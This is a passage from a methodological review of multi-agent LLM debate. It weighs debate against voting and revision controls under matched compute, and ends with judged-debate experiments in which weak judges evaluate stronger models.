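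Choi and colleagues also compared debate with a vote when the agents' system prompts gave them different personas, such as mathematician, lawyer and economist. The vote used the debaters' first answers, so both procedures had the same personas. On GSM8K, the average single agent scored 80.5%, the two-round debate 80.3% and the vote 93.7%. On professional medicine, with a different set of personas, debate scored 84.2% and the vote 82.4%. A vote like this is the natural extension of the prompt-matched single call, because it adds samples without changing the system prompts.

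Larger models gave similar results. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-32B scored 75.7% with a single call, 94.0% with debate and 94.3% with a vote. The single-call score is lower than the 7B model's 87.1%, so part of the gain from debate and voting may come from recovering unreadable or unfinished answers. With three GPT-4 agents, debate and voting differed by about one point or less on all four benchmarks after one round.

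### Why discussion might not improve the average answer

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model of debate in which each agent has a numerical weight for every possible answer.

1. An agent chooses an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight.
2. Every agent answers, and each agent reads the answers of its neighbours, including its own.
3. The agent adds one unit of weight to an answer each time it sees that answer.
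4. It answers again using the new weights.

In the full model, the agent first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution and then draws an answer from those probabilities. Averaging over the first draw gives the shares in step 1.

Let $S$ now be an agent's total weight, $p$ its share for the correct answer and $n$ the number of answers it reads. If its neighbours' average belief in the correct answer is also $p$, it expects to read $np$ correct answers. Its expected belief after the update is

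$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{new}}] = \frac{Sp + np}{S+n} = p$$

A sequence with this property, in which the expected next value always equals the current one, is a martingale. The expected belief after any number of rounds therefore equals the initial belief.

For example, suppose each of five agents starts with a weight of 7 for the correct answer and 3 for the wrong one. The expected number of correct answers is 3.5, so the expected new belief is $(7+3.5)/15 = 0.7$. The belief rises to 0.8 if all five answer correctly and falls to 0.6 if only two do.

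The theorem concerns an individual agent's accuracy, so it does not by itself show how discussion affects the final vote. In the example, a vote of five agents is correct 83.7% of the time before discussion and 82.6% after one round. Once the agents have read the same answers, they share the same new belief, and a chance majority for the wrong answer can mislead all of them. If the starting weights were 0.7 and 0.3, each answer would influence the agents more, and the vote's accuracy would fall to 78.0%. Discussion improves the vote on questions where the initial belief in the correct answer is below one half. With starting weights of 3 and 7, for instance, accuracy rises from 16.3% to 17.4%.

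### When the martingale argument fails

The most important assumption is that agents count answers without judging the reasons for them. In the hotel-laundry problem from Du and colleagues, an agent corrected its count after reading another agent's working. The model's update rule gives every answer the same influence, whether the working behind it is correct or faulty, so the theorem cannot settle whether good arguments help. If each correct answer added two units of weight instead of one, the expected belief in the example would rise from 0.70 to 0.75 in a single round.

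The argument also depends on which agents read each other's answers. The condition on the neighbours' beliefs holds when identical agents all read one another, but it can fail when three agents form a line and only the middle one reads both others. In one example from Choi and colleagues, the three beliefs after the first round are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.25. The middle agent's belief is 0.40, but the answers it reads have an expected average of about 0.38, so its expected belief falls slightly.

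Agents with different models or roles may start with different beliefs, which also breaks the condition. An individual agent's expected accuracy can then change, but the group's combined belief remains a martingale if every agent reads all the answers and has the same total weight. Choi and colleagues leave debates in which agents speak in sequence to future work.

The paper's measurements support the model only in part. For Qwen on CommonsenseQA, the agents' average accuracy barely changed between rounds one and five, from 82.3% to 83.4%, but on formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. The reported rounds may also miss an earlier change. A single Qwen agent scored 81.4% on arithmetic, but the debaters averaged only 54.0% in round one. If round one is the first exchange, as in the paper's notation, accuracy had already fallen by about 27 points, which the model does not predict.

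A more direct test repeated the next round of a formal logic debate five times and compared the average accuracy with the previous round's. In six such comparisons, the two differed by at most 2.3 points.

When Qwen agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority, debate's average after two rounds rose from 73.3% to 76.3%, slightly below the 76.9% from a vote. Choi and colleagues also tried locking an agent's answer as soon as it was correct, which raised the average after five rounds to 82.9%. That method requires the answer key, and repeated guessing would raise the score under this rule even without discussion.

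### Debate against a vote with equal responses

Two years earlier, Huang and colleagues compared debate with voting, using the same number of responses for each. They used the same prompt and model as Du and colleagues but tested all 1,319 GSM8K questions instead of 100. The debate had three agents and two rounds of discussion.

| Responses per question | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5 | |
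| 6 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| 9 | 88.2 | 83.0 |

A single response scored 76.7%. Du and colleagues compared their debate with a vote among the same number of agents, which means three responses here. By that comparison, debate is slightly ahead, but when both methods use nine responses, debate trails the vote by 5.2 points, nearly four times the gap's approximate standard error. The second round of debate used three more responses without improving the score, while adding three more responses to the vote raised its score by 2.9 points.

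These results are for one old model on one math benchmark, but they show that a vote with one sample per debater is too small a baseline, because each debater answers more than once.

### Equal thinking budgets

Counting responses doesn't measure how much reasoning each one contains. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela instead gave each system the same total budget of thinking tokens, which covered intermediate reasoning but not prompts or final answers.

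They begin with a theoretical argument for the single agent. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ the full context available to one agent, and $M$ the messages that agents produce from that context. Because $M$ comes only from $C$, the data-processing inequality gives

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

Here $I$ measures how much information one quantity contains about another. Anyone who has $C$ could generate the same messages and make the same prediction from them, so the best possible predictor given $C$ has an error rate no higher than that of the best predictor given only $M$.

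The argument is valid, but real models are not ideal predictors. By the same inequality, a model's written reasoning cannot contain more information about the answer than the context it was produced from. Yet on MuSiQue, Qwen3-30B's single-call accuracy rose from 20.0% to 27.1% when its thinking budget grew from 100 to 2,000 tokens. Writing out intermediate steps can make existing information easier to use, and messages between agents might do the same. Tran and Kiela allow for this by predicting that several agents can catch up with a single agent when the single agent uses its context poorly.

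They compared a single call with five multi-agent designs:

- A sequential pipeline split the question into ordered steps.
- A parallel pipeline split it into independent subtasks.
- A team of specialists worked on the whole question, with roles such as solver, fact extractor and skeptic.
- Two debaters answered and then criticized each other's answers.
- An ensemble produced independent answers for a judge to choose from.

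The questions came from MuSiQue and FRAMES, another benchmark that requires linking several facts. The table shows the published accuracies averaged over four models and both benchmarks.

| Requested thinking tokens | Single call | Debate | Single call's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 | −8.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 | +1.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 | +3.0 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 | +1.8 |
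| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 | +0.7 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 | +0.6 |

The single call leads at every budget except the smallest, where debate leads. Much of that lead comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES, where debate scored 64.9% and the single call 36.8%. But debate's reported thinking-token count was 317, despite the limit of 100, while the single call's was 84.

Larger budgets also did not equalize the tokens used. With a 10,000-token limit on MuSiQue, Qwen3-30B used 1,462 thinking tokens in a single call and 4,465 in a debate. The single call still scored higher, 27.1% to 24.4%. Because it used fewer tokens, the difference in tokens cannot explain its lead in this case.

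Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception to the general pattern. On MuSiQue with a budget of 5,000, debate scored 47.0% and the standard single call scored 41.9%. Adding an instruction to consider several interpretations raised the single call to 45.5%, most of the way to debate's score. Debate's reported thinking-token count was about twice that of the improved single call, so the remaining difference is not clear evidence for debate.

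Some of the study's confidence intervals are unusually narrow. Qwen's single call scored 26.0% on 1,175 MuSiQue questions, with a published interval of 26.0% to 27.1%, but ordinary sampling error would be about 2.5 points in either direction. A difference of one or two points is therefore weaker evidence than the intervals imply. The single call's nine-point lead with DeepSeek-R1-70B at 1,000 tokens is much harder to attribute to chance.

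The budgets matched, but only the single call had an instruction to be succinct. The debaters also returned only their final answers, so each critic saw the opponent's conclusion without the reasoning. A debate with full arguments could perform differently. The study supports a single call over these systems as a whole, but it does not isolate the effect of debate under a matched prompt.

Tran and Kiela tested when multiple agents catch up with a single call by damaging the model's reasoning text before it wrote an answer. They compared a single call with the sequential pipeline, using Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue with a budget of 1,000 tokens.

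| Change to the reasoning | Single call | Sequential pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 22.9 |
| 30% of tokens replaced at random | 24.3 | 21.7 |
| 50% replaced | 23.1 | 22.3 |
| 70% replaced | 20.0 | 22.5 |

The pipeline overtook the single call only when the damage was severe. Replacing 70% of the text hardly changed the pipeline's accuracy but lowered the single call's by six points. Masking 70% also put the pipeline ahead, by 1.1 points, but deleting 70% or adding up to 30 irrelevant sentences did not. These results fit the prediction about poor use of context, but the experiment did not test debate, and scrambled reasoning is an artificial substitute for a long or confusing document.

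### Several roles, five votes or a larger model?

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to apply more computation to the same evidence, using 300 claims from the fact-checking dataset AVeriTeC. For each claim, every procedure received the same passages, some relevant and some written for other claims, and could not search for more.

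A single judge could mark a claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence or subject to conflicting evidence. The vote used five answers from the same judge, which saw the passages in a different order each time. In the multi-role procedure, called a Tribunal, two agents proposed findings with quotations. Code checked that the quotations were real, and an auditor interpreted them without seeing the proposers' conclusions. Code then either decided the verdict from the remaining findings or abstained. This was not a standard answer debate, because the agents did not revise their answers after reading each other's.

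| Procedure | Correct out of 300 | Calls per claim | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 1.1 | 3,754 |
| Vote of five, 9B | 196 | 5.5 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal alone, 9B | 164 | 3.7 | 17,244 |
| 9B judge, with Tribunal verdicts replacing its own | 195 | 4.8 | about 21,000 |
| One judge, Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 1.1 | 3,824 |

The vote gained 3.3 points over one judge, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 6.7. Replacing the judge's verdict with the Tribunal's decision, whenever it reached one, gained 3.0 points, with an interval of 0.0 to 6.0. The extra roles had no advantage in accuracy over repeated judging with a similar amount of computation.

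The Tribunal scored badly on its own more because it often abstained than because it misread the evidence. It abstained on 132 claims, including 63 that the single judge had answered correctly, and each abstention was scored as "not enough evidence". When the Tribunal did decide, 78% of its verdicts were correct, slightly more than the judge's 75%.

The larger judge was also more cautious. One claim said that two named men received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentence but didn't include the men's names. The 9B judge accepted it as support, which matched the dataset's answer, while the 27B judge rated it insufficient. Pavlíček and colleagues had developed the judge's prompt in earlier work with the 9B model, so a prompt tuned for the larger model might have reduced its disadvantage.

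Their results also show how much shared errors limit a vote. The single judge's accuracy was 62%. If each of five readings had independently had that chance of being correct, a vote among them would have scored at least 72%, but it scored 65.3%. All five readings agreed on 200 of the 300 claims, which is unsurprising because the calls used temperature 0 and differed only in the order of the passages.

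Using another company's model did not guarantee independent errors. The 27B Qwen judge and the 31B Gemma judge were both wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Experimenters who use a mixed group of models need to check whether the models make the same errors, as well as list which models they used.

### Which budget should match?

"Equal computation" can mean several things, and the choice can favour one arm.

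| What the experimenter matches | What it leaves out | Which arm it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Number of calls | The length of each call | Debate, because its later calls include other agents' answers |
| Total tokens read and written | The lower cost of reading tokens | Independent votes, because they do not pay for rereading |
| Limit on thinking tokens | Messages read, final answers and unused budget | Debate when the limit is loose, a single call when the limit cuts the debaters' reasoning short |

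In the earlier cost example, a debate used nine calls and 8,100 tokens, against 500 tokens for a single call. Matching calls gives the vote nine samples, but matching total tokens gives it 16. If samples were independent and correct with probability 0.7 on a two-option question, nine votes would score 90.1% and 15 would score 95.0%. A debate that scored 92% would therefore beat the vote if calls were matched but lose to it if tokens were matched.

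Comparing total tokens can overstate the price of debate, because providers usually charge less for input than for output, and cached text costs less to process. Experiments can match running time instead, but the result then depends on the hardware and on how many calls run at once. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a workshop study that matched estimated running time and found debate 1.3 points ahead of voting, but the difference was within the estimate's uncertainty.

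Extra samples can also be given to a selector, which picks one answer instead of taking a majority vote. With three independent samples that are each correct with probability 0.7, at least one is correct 97.3% of the time, so a perfect selector would far outperform a majority vote. Real selectors are less reliable. In Tran and Kiela's study, a Gemini 2.5 Pro judge that chose among independent answers on FRAMES scored 40.0% with a total budget of 500 thinking tokens, while debate scored 66.0%. With 10,000 tokens, the judge scored 71.9% and debate scored 69.7%. A selector also needs its own prompt and call, so an experimenter should include both in the comparison.

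An experimenter can cover several budgets with one set of samples. In the example above, the experimenter would draw 16 prompt-matched samples per question and calculate the accuracy of votes of three, nine and 16 from them, with a fixed rule for ties. These scores show how much accuracy extra samples add at each budget, but not whether an agent would improve its answer simply by looking at it again, because independent samples are never revised.

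## Do the other agents' arguments matter, or only the chance to revise?

Each debate round gives an agent the other agents' answers and a request to reconsider the question. Suppose a pack of 12 pens costs 9 dollars, and an agent multiplies 9 by 60 and answers that 60 pens cost 540 dollars. It then reads another agent's working and corrects its answer to 45 dollars. It might have found the mistake without seeing that working if the program had only asked it to check its answer.

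### Two controls that keep the revision prompt

In revision without peers, each agent receives the revision prompt and its own earlier answer, but no text from other agents. The unrelated-text control replaces the other agents' arguments with filler sentences or with reasoning about another question. Both controls use the same number of revisions and the same final voting procedure as the debate.

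Let $V_0$ be the accuracy of a vote on the first answers. Let $R$, $U$ and $D$ be the accuracy of the final vote after revision without peers, revision with unrelated text, and debate. Debate's gain over the first vote is then

$$D - V_0 = (R - V_0) + (U - R) + (D - U)$$

The difference $R - V_0$ comes from revising, $U - R$ from having more text in the prompt, and $D - U$ from that text being about the question.

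| Comparison | What a lead for debate rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Debate and revision without peers | The second look produced the whole gain | Whether arguments, bare answers or a longer prompt helped |
| Debate and unrelated text | Any text of that kind would have helped as much | Whether unrelated text lowered the control's score |

An experimenter needs both controls. Suppose agents score 66 when they revise without peers, 60 when they revise after reading unrelated text, and 64 when they debate. Debate beats unrelated text by four points, but only because the unrelated text distracts the agents, and it scores two points below revision with no added text.

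Unrelated text can also help. If the agent with the pen problem reads a solved problem about eggs in boxes, it may copy its method of counting the boxes first. Shuffled words would prevent this, but they look less like a debate.

The revision prompt usually needs a small edit when there are no peers. The experimenter has to remove any sentence about considering what the other agents said, and log the removal, as for a prompt-matched single call.

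### Ten agents with and without each other's answers

Bertalanič and Fortuna ran both controls in *The Cost of Consensus*. Each team had ten copies of one model, either Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B. The agents answered alone in round one and revised in rounds two and three. Debating agents read the final answer, the stated confidence and up to 140 tokens of reasoning from each of the nine others. Agents in the unrelated-text arm instead read reasoning about other questions from the same dataset. Every arm except the single call ended with a vote among the ten agents.

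GSM-Hard contains GSM8K problems with larger, unusual numbers. MMLU-Hard contains questions on college physics, college mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and professional accounting. In the table below, the row for Qwen on GSM-Hard uses 1,017 questions, and every other row uses only 100. Each score is the average of three runs.

| Benchmark and model | Single call | Revision without peers | Unrelated text | Debate | Tokens, revision without peers | Tokens, debate |
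|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 25.6 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 58.8 | 5,396 | 18,240 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 24.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 | 20.7 | 10,707 | 23,816 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 19.7 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 39.3 | 5,335 | 17,809 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 57.3 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 60.7 | 6,170 | 17,401 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 53.7 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 62.0 | 12,831 | 28,631 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 46.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 | 45.0 | 7,009 | 18,723 |

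Debate scored lower than revision without peers in all six rows, and lower than the unrelated-text condition in five. Compared only with a single call, debate would have appeared to more than double Qwen's accuracy on GSM-Hard, but the same agents did slightly better without reading each other's answers.

Voting cannot explain most of Qwen's rise. In round one, at least one of the ten agents was correct on only 39.7% of the GSM-Hard questions, and no vote on those answers could have scored higher. Revision without peers reached 61.0%, so revising added at least 21 points.

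Some of those points may come from the difference in prompts. The starting prompt for GSM-Hard limits the agent to four lines, and the revision prompt does not. One Qwen agent scored 43.5% in a single call with Bertalanič and Fortuna's longer output limit and prompt to work carefully. Removing the four-line limit from round one would show how much of the revision gain comes from extra room to calculate.

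On GSM-Hard, Qwen scored 2.2 points lower with debate than with revision without peers, a small difference but probably a real one. Revision without peers was right and debate wrong on 5.6% of the answers, and the reverse was true on 3.4%. Even if the three runs provided no more information than one, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 0.4 to 4.0 points.

The MMLU-Hard results are less certain. Qwen scored 63, 65 and 54 in the three debate runs and 68, 64 and 68 when revising without peers, so most of the six-point gap comes from one run. At a temperature of 0.7 instead of 0.4, debate scored higher, 61.7 to 60.0. The published p-values also call for caution. For Llama on GSM-Hard, the paper reports 0.155, but its paired counts (about 20 against 15 out of 300) give about 0.5, although neither value is significant.

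Debate used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens as revision without peers. These counts seem to cover only the final round. One Ministral call on GSM-Hard takes 760 tokens, so 30 calls would take about 22,800, more than twice the 10,707 reported. The full procedures therefore use more tokens than the table shows.

### The limits of the ten-agent study

Ministral's result on GSM-Hard is the most extreme in the study. Its first-round vote scored 27.7%. Two revisions without peers raised this to 48.3%, while two rounds of debate lowered it to 20.7%. Of the 27.6 points between debate and revision without peers, 17.0 were also lost in the unrelated-text control, where the agents read about other questions. Only the remaining 10.6 depended on reading about the same question.

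The 350-token output limit on GSM-Hard may have caused part of this collapse. If the token counts do cover one round, Ministral's agents wrote about 338 tokens each when debating and about 253 without peers, so most of the debating agents must have been at or near the limit. Fewer than 1% of the answers were unreadable, but a program can extract a number from an unfinished calculation, and that number will often be wrong. A higher limit removed most of Ministral's debate deficit on MMLU-Hard, but Bertalanič and Fortuna kept the 350-token limit for GSM-Hard.

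In one of the smaller tests with other models, Qwen2.5-32B answered 100 GSM-Hard questions and scored 63.0% after revision without peers, 59.0% with unrelated text and 58.6% in debate. The order was the same as for Ministral, a smaller model, but the gap was much narrower.

The results favoured debate more when the model was a reasoning model. The five-point lead described earlier, 90% against 85% for a single call, came from Qwen3-8B with extended thinking on MMLU-Hard. A vote on the model's first answers scored 86% and revision without peers scored 87%, so debate still led the better control by three points. That lead amounts to three questions in a single run.

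The largest gain from debate came with a mixed team of five Llama and five Ministral agents, which scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard in debate and 50.0% without peers. The same team did worse in debate on MMLU-Hard, scoring 48.0% compared with 54.5% without peers. Agents that make different mistakes may help each other more, but one run on 100 questions per benchmark is too little evidence to show when that happens.

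### How many answers change without any peers?

In a debate, an agent usually sees its peers' answers and reasoning together. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again in three separate calls, all starting from that copy's first answer. It saw nothing from its peers in the first call, only their answers in the second, and their answers and reasoning in the third.

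| Condition | Answers changed | Individual accuracy, disputed questions | Majority vote, all questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | | 36.88 | 76.22 | 3,500 |
| Revision without peers | 36.98 | 42.17 | 77.35 | 4,469 |
| Peers' answers | 46.85 | 44.48 | 77.18 | 4,522 |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 50.56 | 45.87 | 77.35 | 7,019 |

Agents changed about half their answers when they read their peers' reasoning, but they also changed 37% when they read nothing. Without this second condition as a control, a reader might have credited all the changes to persuasion.

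The 37% figure applies only to disputed questions, where the model's answers were unstable from the start. The rate also depends heavily on the model. On the same benchmark, it was 11.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus.

The wording of the request also affects how many answers change. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, a neutral instruction to answer again changed 8.8% of answers, while an explicit instruction to reconsider changed 16.7%. If the debate tells agents to reconsider and the control only asks them to answer again, the difference in wording also contributes to the difference in results.

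Opinions can also change without an exchange. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave language models the personas of Korean citizens and let them discuss policy questions. Each discussion had six agents, three on each side, and lasted three rounds. A separate private survey recorded the agents' positions. With GPT-6-sol, the main model, 35% to 50% of the agents changed sides.

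Jang and colleagues then ran a "sealed monologue", in which every agent spoke for three rounds but saw only its own earlier turns. In five of the six models tested, the groups ended with almost the same average split as after a real discussion. Repeating the survey without any speaking changed 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers and left the groups close to an even split. Writing out arguments therefore seems to have shifted the agents' positions even when no other agent replied.

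Peers did have some effect in individual groups. The difference between the monologue and the discussion exceeded the difference between repeated runs of the same condition by 0.32 agents per group, mostly on the one question that divided the personas before discussion. Restating each agent's starting position in a single line also sharply reduced later changes of position. The experiment shows that a change of position after a discussion is weak evidence of persuasion. It cannot show whether discussion improves accuracy, because these policy questions have no correct answers.

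### Peers' text does change answers

Agents often change their answers alone, but what they read can affect which answer they choose next. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested this with teams of three agents on 2,400 questions about knowledge, values and safety. In each round, the control agents received the same message as the debating agents, but with the other agents' responses removed.

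To find out when an agent settles on its new answer, they stopped it after it had read the message but before it wrote any reasoning, and forced it to choose an option. They then looked only at cases where the agent's answer had changed by the end of the round.

| Model | Early choice matched the new answer, debate | Early choice matched the new answer, revision without peers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
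| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In debate, agents had often switched to the new answer before writing any reasoning of their own. The reasoning they then wrote may sometimes have justified a choice that reading the other agents' responses had already produced.

Batra and colleagues also measured which part of a peer's message had more influence. If an agent first answered $X$ and a peer answered $Y$, the agent's preference for the peer's answer is

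$$m = \log p(Y) - \log p(X)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each option. For Qwen, seeing only the peers' final answers raised $m$ by 0.59. Seeing their reasoning without the final-answer line raised it by 1.31. These changes multiply the odds of choosing $Y$ over $X$ by about 1.8 and 3.7. Reasoning therefore had more influence than a bare answer, although removing the last line does not always hide the answer, because the reasoning may still state it.

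The number of peers who agree also matters. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues built groups of four peers and controlled how many were correct. The agent's accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peers, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. An agent that follows the majority improves when the majority is right, but a vote on the first answers already provides that benefit.

### Better individual answers may not improve the vote

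On the disputed MMLU-Pro questions, agents were 3.7 points more accurate after reading their peers' reasoning than after revising alone, but majority-vote accuracy was identical. Reading the reasoning produced 107 new correct majorities and 107 new wrong ones. It also used 57% more tokens.

The 95% interval for the difference between the votes is −0.59 to +0.59 points, which rules out a one-point gain for these agents and questions. The interval is narrow partly because most of the 4,900 questions never went to a second round. On the disputed questions alone, it would be about ±2.8 points.

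Peers' reasoning also misled some agents. Hao and colleagues found 487 cases in which an agent kept its answer both when it revised alone and when it saw only its peers' answers, but switched to a peer's answer when it read the reasoning. Of these switches, 146 were from a wrong answer to the correct one, 166 were from the correct answer to a wrong one, and 175 were from one wrong answer to another.

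The same difference between individual and voted accuracy appears in the GSM-Hard experiment. Qwen agents that debated were individually correct 56.1% of the time, and those that revised alone 54.0%. Voting raised accuracy by only 2.7 points, to 58.8%, for the agents that debated, but by 7.0 points, to 61.0%, for those that revised alone. The agents that revised alone agreed less often, so voting could cancel more of their errors.

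Batra and colleagues found small accuracy gains from debate, along with more shared errors. They compared accuracy only on multiple-choice questions that had a reference answer and a readable response from every agent. The vote after debate was more accurate than the first vote by 1.2 points for Qwen and Gemma and by 0.5 points for Llama, though Llama's interval included zero. Compared with revision without peers, debate's gains for Qwen and Gemma were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Llama's gain was clear, but largely because revising without peers had lowered its accuracy.

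Debate also increased the share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points compared with revision without peers. The formula for correlated repeated runs also gives the number of independent voters that a group of correlated voters is equivalent to. After twelve rounds on questions where the agents had first disagreed, three debating agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents revising alone. Anyone who treats a unanimous debate as three separate confirmations will therefore be overconfident, even if debate has not lowered accuracy.

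Shared information can do more damage when it directs every agent to the same irrelevant fact. Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, asked the agents in a multi-agent system to identify which component had caused a failure. The study compared four conditions:

1. Agents voted from their own logs of the session.
2. Each agent first wrote an assessment of its own and others' behaviour, then voted.
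3. Agents read everyone's assessments before voting.
4. Agents could also question each other before voting.

Averaged over three models and three benchmarks, writing an assessment raised accuracy by 8.6 points. Sharing the assessments lowered it by 12.9 points, and allowing questions raised it by 0.4.

Most of the loss from sharing came from a benchmark that simulates a trading firm with twelve agents. One analyst's data included financial results dated in the future, which was odd but had not caused the failure. Agents voting independently usually named the real culprit. After reading that many other agents had noticed the odd data, they often added that analyst to their votes. Accuracy fell by 49.0 points with two models and 12.7 with the third. Across the other two benchmarks, it fell by less than one point on average.

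The benefit of self-assessment was uneven too, ranging from a gain of 31.3 points to a loss of 4.1. Unlike in a standard answer debate, the agents in *POIROT* had different jobs and saw different parts of the session. That should have made sharing more useful, since each could supply information the others lacked. The results show how badly sharing can fail, but the average loss of 12.9 points is not a good prediction for a math debate.

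### Can more specific advice from peers help?

Agents might help each other more if they addressed specific mistakes instead of only showing their own solutions. Bao, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Answer Sharing* with a procedure called TrueMAD. Before each revision, every agent writes advice to each other agent about the recipient's latest answer. Each agent then reads the advice it received along with all the answers and decides what to change.

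With four agents, this adds twelve advice calls to every revision round. Over five rounds, including the independent first answers, TrueMAD makes 68 calls, while an ordinary debate makes 20. Bao and colleagues therefore added two controls with the same number of extra calls. ComputeMAD uses the extra calls to write general notes on the group's answers and gives each agent three notes at random. In Self-AdviceMAD, each agent uses them to write three critiques of its own answer.

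They tested Qwen3-30B-A3B on 90 problems from the high-school math competition AIME, 198 questions from GPQA-Diamond, and 200 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. The scores are the average accuracy of individual agents in the final round, over three runs.

| Procedure | AIME | GPQA-Diamond | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 29.81 | 54.12 | 77.88 | 53.94 |
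| ComputeMAD | 31.48 | 56.40 | 77.08 | 54.99 |
| Self-AdviceMAD | 33.33 | 54.55 | 75.21 | 54.36 |
| TrueMAD | 35.37 | 58.00 | 79.29 | 57.55 |

TrueMAD's average was 2.6 points above ComputeMAD's and 3.2 above Self-AdviceMAD's, so extra calls alone did not reproduce its full gain. Better revision instructions did not either, as an ordinary debate with a general instruction to evaluate peers critically improved by only 0.1 to 1.1 points across the three benchmarks.

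This is the best evidence here that what copies of one model say to each other can improve accuracy, but the differences are uncertain. On AIME, TrueMAD led Self-AdviceMAD by two points, but TrueMAD's scores had a standard deviation of 2.4 points between runs. Each procedure also generated its own first answers, so one may have started with a better set. Bao and colleagues therefore describe the comparison as supporting evidence, not definitive proof of cause.

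The controls also don't test whether agents need peers at all. In Self-AdviceMAD, agents still read all the other agents' answers, so the comparison only tests who should write the advice. The experiment lacks a vote among 68 independent samples, an important omission because Choi and colleagues found that voting alone beat ordinary debate on average. A stronger version would use the same first answers to start TrueMAD, both existing controls, and a new arm in which agents revise without seeing any peer's text.

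## What must be held equal when a judge decides after hearing a debate?

Researchers can compare a judged debate with several other ways of informing the same judge. Suppose a strong model answers the pen problem with 540 dollars, and a weaker model has to judge whether that is correct. The judge could check the answer without help, read the strong model's defence of it, or read a critic's objection that 60 pens are only five packs. Each version gives the judge different text and often different instructions.

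### The judge's baselines

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared five conditions on code and logic tasks. A proposer model answers the question, and a critic agrees or disagrees with the answer.

| Condition | What the judge receives |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | The question, which the judge solves itself |
| Opening-only consultancy | The question and the proposer's answer |
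| Consultancy | The same, with the proposer's speeches in defence of its answer |
| Opening-only debate | The question, the proposer's answer and the critic's opening statement |
| Full debate | The same, with further speeches from both models |

The direct-answer condition measures how well the judge solves problems, while the other conditions measure how well it checks someone else's solution. Direct answering is a fair baseline only when the judge chooses between the same candidate answers with and without a debate. The other conditions can be usefully compared in pairs.

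| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Opening-only consultancy and consultancy | A one-sided defence |
| Opening-only consultancy and opening-only debate | The critic's first statement |
| Consultancy and full debate | The critic, when the proposer also argues |
| Opening-only debate and full debate | The later speeches |

These comparisons work only if every condition uses the same proposed answers. Elasky and colleagues reused each answer in every condition, so a lucky answer could not favor one condition over another.

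The judge also needs the same instructions for checking an answer and reporting a verdict in every condition, apart from the descriptions of the speakers. The proposer needs the same prompt whether or not it faces a critic. Consultancy has no critic, so any general advice in the critic's prompt, such as "test the answer on a small example", should also go into the judge's prompt in every condition.

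It also matters whether the adviser is assigned its answer or chooses it. In many studies, the experimenter assigns the adviser an answer that is wrong half the time, so a judge that always agrees scores 50%. If the adviser defends its own answer and is right 74% of the time, the same judge scores 74%. Elasky and colleagues chose this second design, called open consultancy, because making the adviser defend answers it would not have given can make consultancy artificially weak.

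### When only the debaters can read the text

The early evidence for judged debate came largely from experiments in which the judge could not read the text under debate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues had debaters argue over questions about a hidden passage. Human judges were correct 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the passage but used language models as debaters, and found that debate helped both human and model judges.

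In experiments where the judge can't read the passage, a judge working alone sees no quotations from it either, so debate's advantage over that judge comes partly from the facts the debaters pass on. Consultancy is a better control because the adviser has read the passage, but two debaters may still quote more of it than one adviser. An experimenter can limit debate and consultancy to the same number of quoted words, and add an arm in which the judge reads the quotations without any argument.

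In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison of debate with consultancy to mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images, and found smaller gains from debate. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage also weakens when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that some of the earlier gain came from finding evidence. In Elasky and colleagues' own experiments, the judge sees the full problem and the full proposed answer.

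### Why accuracy can mislead here

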